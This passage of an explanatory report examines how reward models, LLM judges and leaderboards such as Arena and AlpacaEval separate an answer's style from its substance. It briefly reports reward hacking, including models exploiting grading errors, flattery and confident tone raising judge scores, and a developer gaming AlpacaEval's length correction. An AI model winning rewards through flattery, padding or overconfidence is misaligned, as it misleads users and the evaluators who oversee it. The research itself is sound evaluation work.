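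| Complexity | Wording that children can follow | Wording for someone who has finished high school | An expert's vocabulary |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Average for the request | Particularly long, whether from padding or rich detail |

A higher score for helpfulness, correctness or coherence is always better. Scores for complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, so a developer can decide later how long or technical answers should be.

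The annotators' guidelines include an example in which a user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for correctness, 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence saying the same thing also gets 4 for correctness, but its helpfulness score falls to 3 and its verbosity score rises to 2. Style affects the helpfulness rating here but not the correctness rating. In another example, an answer that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is easy to follow.

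Some of the attributes mix style and substance. Coherence covers both contradictions and unclear wording, and correctness includes completeness, which often takes more words.

Annotators also agreed less about style than about correctness. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, the final ratings scored 0.79 for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The figure for correctness started at 0.47 and rose to 0.79 only after NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and discarded about half of all the annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement removed may have been real differences in taste. A developer who scores style separately therefore gets a noisier measure of style than of correctness, and removing disagreement to reduce the noise may favour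 the most common taste.

### Ratings compared with preferences

The HelpSteer2 annotators also said which of the two answers they preferred, and how strongly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared these choices with the ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record every difference that people notice.

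The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7%. Training on the ratings first and then on the preferences raised the score to 93.7%, so each kind of data improved the result.

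Using all five ratings gave 92.4%, slightly less than helpfulness alone, even though the researchers had tuned the weights on RewardBench itself. They also note that with a single rating they don't have to weigh conflicting attributes. The extra ratings therefore did little to help predict which answer is better overall. But separate scores are meant to stop good presentation from compensating for errors, and a single helpfulness rating can't show whether it has.

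The choice of reward model may also affect length. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against two reward models. Its average answer shrank from 1,729 characters to 1,506 with the reward model built from HelpSteer2's separate ratings, but grew to 1,843 with the one that had also learned from preferences. The longer answers did better with LLM judges, scoring 43.8 against 38.2 on AlpacaEval even after its correction for length. The two reward models also differed in underlying model and accuracy, so the separate ratings may not explain the difference.

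### What annotators are told about style and truth

NVIDIA published the instructions that annotators followed when choosing between answers. When criteria conflicted, annotators were to put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Providing a table the user had asked for counted as following instructions, not as formatting. Annotators were to search the internet when unsure of a fact and to penalise unnecessary length. If two answers were otherwise tied, they were usually to prefer the shorter one.

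The guidelines for the strength of a preference are less strict about this order. Annotators were to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, but also if the answers differed greatly in readability and formatting. The best formula in *HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplies each pair's contribution to training by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, so a pair with a large gap in formatting gets the same triple weight as a pair in which one answer is false.

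Annotators also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers used a language model to classify the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidance had worked. But 30.3% mentioned coherence or clarity and 23.6% mentioned length, compared with 61.4% for correctness or completeness. If coherence, clarity and length count as style, annotators considered it often. Annotators may also have left out influences they didn't notice, so it isn't possible to tell from their explanations how much style affected their choices.

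### Kimi K2's division of the reward

Moonshot, for example, handled checkable and subjective tasks differently when training Kimi K2, its July 2025 model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the use of verifiable rewards for mathematics, science, logic and code. For complex instructions, a program checked requirements such as length, and an LLM judge assessed those that needed interpretation. Moonshot also checked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

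For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2's developers had the model grade its own answers. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, and a version of it acting as a critic compared them in pairs against written criteria. The developers first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with answers to checkable tasks, to tie its more subjective judgements to objective results.

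Three core criteria applied to these comparisons. Under "clarity and relevance", an answer should cover what the user wants without unnecessary detail, and should pick one option when the user asks for a choice. Under "conversational fluency and engagement", it should read as natural dialogue, make relevant observations and use a tone that suits the occasion. Under "objective and grounded interaction", it should focus on the request respectfully and neutrally, without flattery or remarks about the conversation itself.

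To prevent reward hacking, the developers prohibited answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good or how well they meet the request. Both habits could raise a judge's score without improving the answer, and both are easy to recognise. A narrow ban on each is probably more reliable than a general instruction to ignore charm.

The core criteria don't cover whether an answer is true. The developers relied on other parts of the system for that, including a separate judge that checked for factual claims unsupported by the material given to the model. They also wrote criteria for particular kinds of task.

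The critic doesn't keep the criteria separate when it ranks the answers, either. The developers let it weigh the criteria against its own priors, even though they could mark some criteria as mandatory. An outsider can read the core criteria but can't tell how large an error a more engaging answer can contain and still rank higher.

The developers admit that their rubric may favour confident answers to ambiguous or subjective questions, because the rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" and the clarity criterion rewards a single decisive answer. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They don't estimate how often this happens. The developers say the rules penalise hedging, but neither of the two published prohibitions mentions it.

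This weakness comes from how the rubric classifies confidence, and a developer could avoid it while still scoring style separately. NVIDIA instructs annotators to treat uncertainty as part of correctness, and to prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. Suitable hedges then count toward accuracy, so rewarding brisk writing is less likely to remove them.

Later systems have also combined automatic checks with rubrics. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the example of Omni Thinker, which uses rule-based rewards together with rubric-based preferences for dialogue and writing.

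### Letting the user choose

Separate ratings also make it possible to leave some choices to the user. NVIDIA's SteerLM method trains a model to produce answers that match a requested set of ratings. In the version that Wang and colleagues developed for HelpSteer2, the ideal model follows Bayes' rule. For a given prompt,

P(answer | ratings) ∝ P(ratings | answer) × P(answer),

where P(answer) is the starting model's probability of writing the answer, and P(ratings | answer) is the probability that the answer would earn the requested ratings. The researchers asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but 2 on complexity and verbosity, which gave better results than asking for 4 on everything. In principle, someone who wanted a shorter or more technical answer could change the last two numbers and leave the request for correctness at 4.

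Other researchers have reused NVIDIA's data for similar purposes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used HelpSteer2's ratings to define many preferences and test how well models could adapt to each. *ORBIT* (2026) used questions from the original HelpSteer to steer a small Llama model towards helpful, coherent and concise answers without retraining it.

A reward can respect each user's choices only if the reward model can follow them. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with four LLM judges and two trained reward models. They created 288 imaginary users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from responses to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. Each user preferred long or short answers, hard or easy reading, a confident or hesitant manner, and a warm or cold tone. For 24 prompts, GPT-4o wrote answers that varied in both values and style, and the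 judges and reward models had to pick the answer each user would prefer, across 165,888 comparisons.

With a user's full profile, containing about 200 statements about values and four about style, even the best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just those statements. Even so, the gap suggests that a preference is much harder for models to follow in a long profile than on its own.

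With no information about the user, the judges also tended to choose longer, colder and harder-to-read answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose concise ones. Accuracy was about three percentage points lower for warmth than for the other kinds of style.

In some of Ghate and colleagues' comparisons, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the judges weren't told which mattered more, they chose the answer with the matching style more often, by an average of about 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the profile contained only four statements about values and four about style, so the number of value statements doesn't explain the result.

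Labelling style separately may not stop it from overriding content. The study's profiles listed values and style separately, and the judges still put style first. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the judges which should take priority, so developers should state the priority. The study was limited, though, because its users were imaginary, its answers all came from one model, and it tested only conflicts between style and values. A judge that puts tone above a user's views on religion might not put it above factual accuracy.

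Letting users choose how confident a model sounds is also harder to justify than letting them choose how long its answers are. A short answer can still be true, but rewarding a model for answering an uncertain question confidently when a user asks it to will encourage it to overstate what it knows.

### Combining the scores

However carefully annotators separate their ratings, most reinforcement learning methods need a single reward for each answer. In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues calculated it as

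0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose the weights that best separated the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical answers, all with a helpfulness rating of 3. The last column adds a threshold, so an answer scores zero unless its correctness rating is at least 3, the lowest rating that rules out misleading information.

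| Answer | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear | 3 | 4 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Accurate but unclear | 3 | 2 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Partly wrong but clear | 2 | 4 | 5.35 | 0 |
| Partly wrong and unclear | 2 | 2 | 4.45 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the clear answer with errors beats the accurate but unclear one, because two points of coherence are worth 0.9 and one point of correctness is worth 0.8. Making the wrong answer clearer also raises its reward by 0.9, even if its errors remain. The threshold prevents both problems by rewarding clarity only in answers that are accurate enough.

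The weighted sum would usually work better than it does in this example, because helpfulness and correctness nearly always moved together in HelpSteer2. If both fell by one point, the reward would drop by 1.45, and coherence would have to rise by more than three points to offset that. Clear but wrong answers would then seldom score higher than accurate ones, though training would still reward polishing wrong ones.

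Fitted weights can also reward a style that nobody chose. When the researchers tested the same reward model on RewardBench, the best weights they found included 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. With these weights, moving from high-school vocabulary to expert vocabulary adds 1.1 points, more than a one-point gain in correctness would add. The researchers left both attributes out of the training reward.

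Giving correctness the largest weight didn't guarantee a more truthful model. After reinforcement learning with this reward, the model's score on a general chat test rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format they used for TruthfulQA. The drop may therefore be due more to the format than to a loss of truthfulness.

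Rubric rewards often use weighted sums too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, marked each criterion 1 if the answer met it and 0 if not, then calculated

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Rubrics can include criteria for tone and format as well as reasoning. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to the right diagnosis and 1 to each of ten smaller points, many of them about presentation. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets all ten smaller points scores 10/15 (0.67), which is higher than the 9/15 (0.60) for an answer with the right diagnosis that meets only four of them.

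Li and colleagues used a threshold when selecting examples for fine-tuning, but they applied it to the total score, so it doesn't prevent this trade. Their method still raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, from 22.8 to 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. But HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so it may share some of the method's weaknesses.

One drawback of the threshold described above is that a model gets no reward for improving from completely wrong to half right. A developer can fix this by rewarding correctness at every level and adding the reward for style only when an answer passes the threshold.

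Grading errors are a more serious difficulty. If a grader mistakenly gives the clear but partly wrong answer a 3 for correctness, the answer's weighted sum rises from 5.35 to 6.15, but its reward under the threshold jumps from 0 to 6.15. Training will then strongly reinforce whatever caused the mistake, and fluent, confident writing is a likely cause. A threshold works best when an automatic check decides correctness. It is riskier for open-ended questions, where developers most want to reward style.

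Splitting a grade into criteria doesn't necessarily make the grader more reliable. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) cites evidence that an answer's length and position affect the scores LLM judges give when grading against rubrics, and that models can exploit grading errors to earn higher rewards without doing the task better. The paper proposes a grader called SAURON, which checks an AI agent's claims against a record of what the agent did and the final state of its work before judging each criterion. This could help with a coding task, but most advice doesn't come with such a record.

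Human graders may also let one general impression affect every rating. In HelpSteer2, the same annotator rates an answer on all five attributes, so someone who likes an answer may mark it up for correctness as well as clarity. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues say this is because nearly all the answers were coherent, so helpfulness depended mostly on accuracy. A general impression that raised both ratings could also produce this correlation.

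The other ratings don't settle the question. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, but an annotator who likes an answer has no obvious reason to rate it as longer. Coherence's correlation of only 0.50 is more encouraging, although coherence ratings had little room to vary because they averaged 3.64 out of 4. For a better test, researchers could write two versions of each answer that differ only in clarity, give them to different annotators, and compare the correctness ratings.

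## Whether style and content can be separated statistically

Most preference data doesn't include matched versions of each answer, so researchers have to estimate afterwards how much style contributed. The best-known attempt comes from Arena, the voting website described earlier, which was then called Chatbot Arena.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard, while Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. That August, LMSYS, the research group behind Arena, tested whether presentation explained these rankings. *Does style matter?* describes the method, which the group called style control.

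Arena normally ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a logistic regression on the votes to estimate a strength, β, for each model. Style control adds four terms to the formula:

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in number of tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the style coefficients, the γs, from the same votes as the βs.

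For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, as (left − right) / (left + right). Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients can be compared.

The two sets of coefficients have different meanings. A model's β now represents how well it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own on all four measures. A γ represents how far votes move with one measure, whichever model wrote the answer. LMSYS ran the regression three ways:

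| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

When length and the three Markdown features (headers, bold type and lists) are all included, the coefficient for length is eight times the next largest. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a lead of one standard deviation in length raises the win rate in an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. The same lead in lists raises it to just under 51%.

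The coefficients in the table depend on which variables the regression includes. When LMSYS left out length, as the last row shows, the coefficient for lists more than tripled and the one for bold type nearly tripled, even though the voters were the same. Heavily formatted answers tend to be longer, so without a length term, the formatting terms picked up some of length's effect. The length coefficient could also be too large, because longer answers may be more complete and more correct, and the regression has no term for either.

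Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably. These are some of the overall ranks, in which models can tie:

| Model | No control | Length | Markdown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

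On the prompts that Arena classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose one place on hard prompts.

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the Markdown control than from the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves in the ranking depends on the coefficient multiplied by how much the model's style differs from its rivals', and on how close the neighboring models' scores are. Length therefore matters most for votes in general, but not necessarily for a given model.

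### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, extended the method to emoji and sentiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of each model's responses on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was. LMArena reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings once the regression included these features, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the analysts removed the formatting features.

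Arena also published raw win rates for each pairing of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. More surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to roast them and then vote for the one that does. Those users requested a harsh tone, much as the user in the earlier example requested a lowercase description of the ocean. A single coefficient for each tone averages over such requests and those where the same tone would be a failure.

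Another problem with the scale is that it counts being "mildly critical" as a negative tone and being highly encouraging as a very positive one. A model that correctly tells a user that their business plan has a flaw may therefore count as negative in style. If voters mark it down, the regression will attribute the loss to tone and partly offset it in the model's score, which may be fair. But the regression would do the same for a model that was critical without cause, because it doesn't measure whether the plan was any good.

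### How Arena uses style control now

Style control began as an extra view of the leaderboard and is now standard for text. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on an independent tracking site, lists it as the default view on 28 October 2026. Arena's *FAQ* says that one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model is that such features are easy to add. Arena's public archive includes the text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so readers who disagree with the adjustment can consult the unadjusted rankings. LMArena has also published the code.

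LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the coefficients fairly stable in ordinary chat votes from April to July 2025. The accompanying dataset lists token and Markdown counts as its style-control data, without mentioning emoji or sentiment. But coefficients from one setting may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site noticed style had different effects on votes about search answers, and made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied those effects.

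In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct for an answer's position. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term to the regression to absorb that preference. Position is much easier to control for than length, because appearing on the left can't make an answer better, and so the whole effect should be removed.

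### A worked example

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, so its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Its answers are 600 tokens long and the rival's are 200, so the proportional difference in length is (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5. If we ignore LMSYS's rescaling and assume a length coefficient of 0.6, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the log-odds. The remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

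If the lengths of these two models' responses never varied, the votes between them alone could not determine the length coefficient. A strength gap of 0.405 with no length effect fits a 60% win rate exactly, as does a gap of 0.105 with a coefficient of 0.6. A coefficient of 1.0 would also fit, and would make the winning model the weaker of the two. Arena avoids this problem by using the same style coefficients for every model, so votes between many other pairs, with many other combinations of lengths, determine the value.

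Even if the coefficient of 0.6 exactly describes how votes change with length, it isn't clear how much to subtract. The extra 400 tokens might repeat the first 200 in different words, in which case they should add nothing to the model's score. Or they might contain steps the user needed to understand the answer.

| Share of the length effect that comes from useful content | Amount to subtract | Remaining log-odds | Fair win rate |
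|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.105 | 53% |
| Half | 0.15 | 0.255 | 56% |
| All | 0 | 0.405 | 60% |

The votes and token counts are the same in all three rows. A million more votes would make the coefficient more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. That requires other evidence, such as a person checking what the extra tokens contain.

At one extreme, in the first row, length is a confounder. It affects the outcome and happens to differ between the things compared, which distorts the comparison, so controlling for it makes the comparison fairer. At the other extreme, in the last row, length is a mediator, a step in how a cause produces its effect. The better model explains more, which takes more words, and voters prefer the explanation. Controlling for length in that case removes part of what the comparison was meant to measure.

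LMSYS writes that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation", and warns that length and quality may share causes that its regression doesn't include. It gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be right.

The adjustment can also err in the other direction. Suppose models write longer answers to questions they handle badly. Their longest answers would then tend to be their worst, and some of the votes those answers lost because of errors would be attributed to length. The regression would underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake, and style control would remove too little of its effect.

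Scale AI's leaderboard uses nearly the same regression, with length, Markdown and the time each answer took to load as features. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that the delay may be a proxy for something it didn't measure.

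Scale AI found that the versions of Claude that reason at length before answering did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but not on easy ones. The reasoning versions are also slower. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. Some of that fall may correct for voters favouring answers just because they were slow, but some may penalise the model for the reasoning that improved its answers. The votes don't show how much of the fall is due to each.

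Style control is still useful. Using the uncontrolled ranking also means assuming that the last row of the table is always true and every vote won by length was deserved. A reader with both rankings can at least see how much a model's position depends on how one treats length. ChatGPT-4o stayed first under both in 2024, so its position didn't depend on that choice. If a model falls from sixth to 18th, someone should read its answers to judge whether it deserved the votes it won by length.

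### Length control for an LLM judge

The length correction in AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark mentioned earlier, predates Arena's by a few months. The benchmark has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers as its baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Slightly simplified, their formula is

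P(model wins) = sigmoid(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × g)

where θ is the model's general strength against the baseline, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, the researchers set d to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

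"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for response length by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The second result supports correcting the judge for length, but it isn't evidence that people's own preference for longer answers is a mistake. Arena hadn't introduced style control at that point, so the researchers were comparing their ranking with votes in which people also favored longer answers. Correcting a judge that favored length more than people do would produce this improvement.

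Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, which is more accurate than calling it a confounder, since the model decides how much to write. "Undesirable" is a value judgement they add to the statistics. They acknowledge that the method assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long. Someone who thinks choosing the right length is part of answering well wouldn't want that comparison.

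Unlike Arena, AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so it matters more that each model's answers vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the formula has to extrapolate to lengths not found in that model's answers. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where these are missing.

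A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the rest and close to the baseline in length. The truncated answers lost, but the formula attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the overall win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly supports a larger one, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

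### Length or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, investigated what LLM judges respond to when they prefer longer answers. They proposed that an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability, which covers traits such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and its information mass, which usually grows with length. They measured information mass as entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is.

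In one experiment, the researchers pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length but added no information. The GPT-4 judge preferred the original. It also preferred GPT-4's normal answers to ones that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details. When the researchers simply asked for more detail, however, both the win rate and the entropy rose. So this judge preferred longer answers when the length added new material, not for the length alone.

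This moves the example's table towards the lower rows by an unknown amount. Entropy measures how much new text there is, not whether it is useful to the person who asked. An invented anecdote, for example, has high entropy because it is highly unpredictable. The researchers also assumed that the two components can be added together, and used GPT-4 as both writer and judge.

They then built a benchmark that avoids regression. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers in bands of 200 words, from under 200 up to 1,000, and the judge compares each model's answer with the reference in the same band. They also asked people to make the same comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three different prompts:

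| Prompt asked for | People, usual reference | AlpacaEval's length-controlled rate | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answers | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that the length-controlled rate is badly out of line with human judgement. That comparison seems unfair, because the people in the first column judged the answers at their actual lengths, whereas the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. The third column comes much closer to measuring the same thing, and in every row the length-controlled rate is nearer to it than to the first. The two still differ by nearly ten points in the last row, perhaps because that prompt made the answers both better and longer,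 which is the situation where regression works worst.

Matching lengths is more transparent than adjusting for them, since people can read the two answers and vote. But it has the same mediation problem. If longer answers win because they contain more, comparing them only with equally long answers removes the credit for that content. The method also can't reward brevity. In the researchers' case study, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive and a model replies with an essay of more than 500 words. People preferred the much shorter usual reference answer, but when the reply is compared with another essay, its length no longer counts against it.

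### Counterfactual pairs made by rewriting

Regression works with existing answers. Researchers can instead create the comparison they need, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed features such as bold type from answers. A short program can make layout changes like these, but changing tone or length requires rewriting the text, usually with a language model.

A language model told to change one attribute of a text may change others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to make negative film reviews positive without changing anything else. One reviewer had called a film the worst ever, after explaining that only kindness had raised its rating from 1 to 2. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so the new review contradicts itself. If a reward model scores the new version lower, the cause may be the contradiction rather than the positive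 sentiment.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a review begins with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, without being asked. In one case the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a naive reader would conclude that the model penalized reviews for beginning with a vowel.

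The researchers solve this by rewriting the review twice. GPT-4o rewrites the corrected review so that it begins with a vowel again, and the researchers compare the two rewrites, both free of typos. Both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero, as it should be. Across the experiment, estimates from single rewrites became less accurate as the researchers added typos, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

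This works even if the second rewrite doesn't restore the original. To make another review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend", and when it reversed the rewrite, it wrote "my ex-girlfriend". The comparison is between the two rewrites, and both say "ex-girlfriend", so that change couldn't affect the difference between them.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to or subtract from the reward independently of the feature under study. Fixing typos satisfies the first assumption because GPT-4o does it in both directions. The researchers present the assumptions as sufficient and don't claim that they always hold.

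The first assumption seems to fail for length. A rewriter that shortens an answer has to leave something out, perhaps an exception or an example, and when it lengthens the answer again, it may add something different. The long version has more content than the short one whether the rewriter is shortening or lengthening, so rewriting twice doesn't cancel the difference. A reward model's preference for the long version could still be a preference for its content. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than by comparing existing long and short answers, and suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Even the smaller effects may partly reflect content.

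They also had no objective test of whether a rewrite was good, so they relied on reading samples. Reading samples is an inexpensive safeguard, given that rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60. A careful study of length or clarity would also have someone list the claims in each version and discard pairs whose lists differ.

Researchers could use counterfactual pairs with human voters as well as reward models. Arena could show some users an answer with its Markdown and others the same answer without it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials. A trial would directly measure how formatting affects votes, which the regression can only estimate.

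### Which kinds of style each method can isolate

Layout is the only one of the four kinds of style described earlier that these methods can separate from content with much confidence. The table lists length separately because it behaves so differently from bold type.

| Kind of style | Regression on votes | Matching lengths | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Roughly | No | Yes |
| Length | No, only together with content | No, only together with content | Only when the extra words are padding |
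| Clarity and organisation | Not without a measure of clarity | No | Partly, if someone checks the claims |
| Tone | Partly | No | Yes for friendliness, no for praise |
| Expressed confidence | No | No | Rarely |

Regression can estimate the effect of layout only roughly, because answers with lists may also be better organised. Deleting an answer's list markers but not its words avoids this problem, although a long list can become hard to read without its markers, in which case the edit also affects clarity.

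Researchers can't count clarity the way they count headers. They could have an LLM judge grade it and add the grades to the regression, but the grades might well reflect how convincing the judge found an answer. Rewriting is more promising, but it has another side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter tends to drop qualifications when it simplifies a paragraph and add them when it makes one more complicated.

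A rewriter can make an answer warmer or cooler without changing its verdicts, but Arena's sentiment labels put changes in warmth and changes in verdict on the same scale.

Expressed confidence is hard to separate from content with any of the three methods, because changing it usually changes the claim. A researcher can instead collect questions with known answers, write confident and hesitant versions of both right and wrong replies, and see which ones people choose. This measures whether people reward confidence when it's justified, which a developer needs to know before training on their votes, though it doesn't separate confidence from content.

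## What people reward when they compare answers

Arena's style control counts tokens and formatting, so it can't show whether voters liked a longer answer for its length or for its extra content. Two studies from 2026 measured many more features of the answers that people judged. Length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature in one study, but wordier answers did slightly worse in the other.

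### Substance and sycophancy in HUMAINE

The second result comes from Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on an ongoing study of how people experience AI. Prolific recruits research participants and sells AI developers access to them. In *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare*, for example, it offers AI labs access to more than 20,000 doctors, nurses and other health professionals. The company therefore benefits if developers believe that human judgement is valuable and hard to replace, and its conclusions support both beliefs.

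In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), each participant chats with two unnamed models on any subject, sending every message to both. After at least three turns (the median is six), the participant compares the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety, then picks an overall winner or declares a tie. Participants earn about £9 an hour, and an automatic monitor warns those who type one-word messages or paste the same text repeatedly.

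By June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and US had taken part and cast about 50,000 decisive votes on 51 models. An LLM judge also scored the conversations for wordiness, sycophancy and other traits, and for how well the model achieved the user's goal. Prolific uses the goal score as its measure of substance.

Prolific counted two kinds of vote. In a "taste win", the more effective answer won without being wordier or more flattering. In a "cheap win", the winner was less effective but wordier or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1, which Prolific presents as evidence that the public has better taste than many AI researchers assume.

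The ratio covers only a minority of votes, though. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided on surface qualities has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, while the gap between taste wins and cheap wins has narrowed from about ten percentage points in mid-2025 to six in 2026. If "decided on surface qualities" means cheap wins, taste wins make up only about 15% to 17% of votes, and around three-quarters of votes are neither. The ratio would also have fallen to about 1.7 by 2026. Prolific thinks the gap is shrinking because models have become more alike in substance, so style decides more contests.

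A regression on 49,383 votes uses more of the data. The odds ratios below show how much the odds of winning change when one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation on a feature. The middle column also controls for each model's overall strength, and the last column converts that odds ratio into a win rate for an otherwise even match.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, model strength held fixed | Win rate |
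|---|---|---|---|
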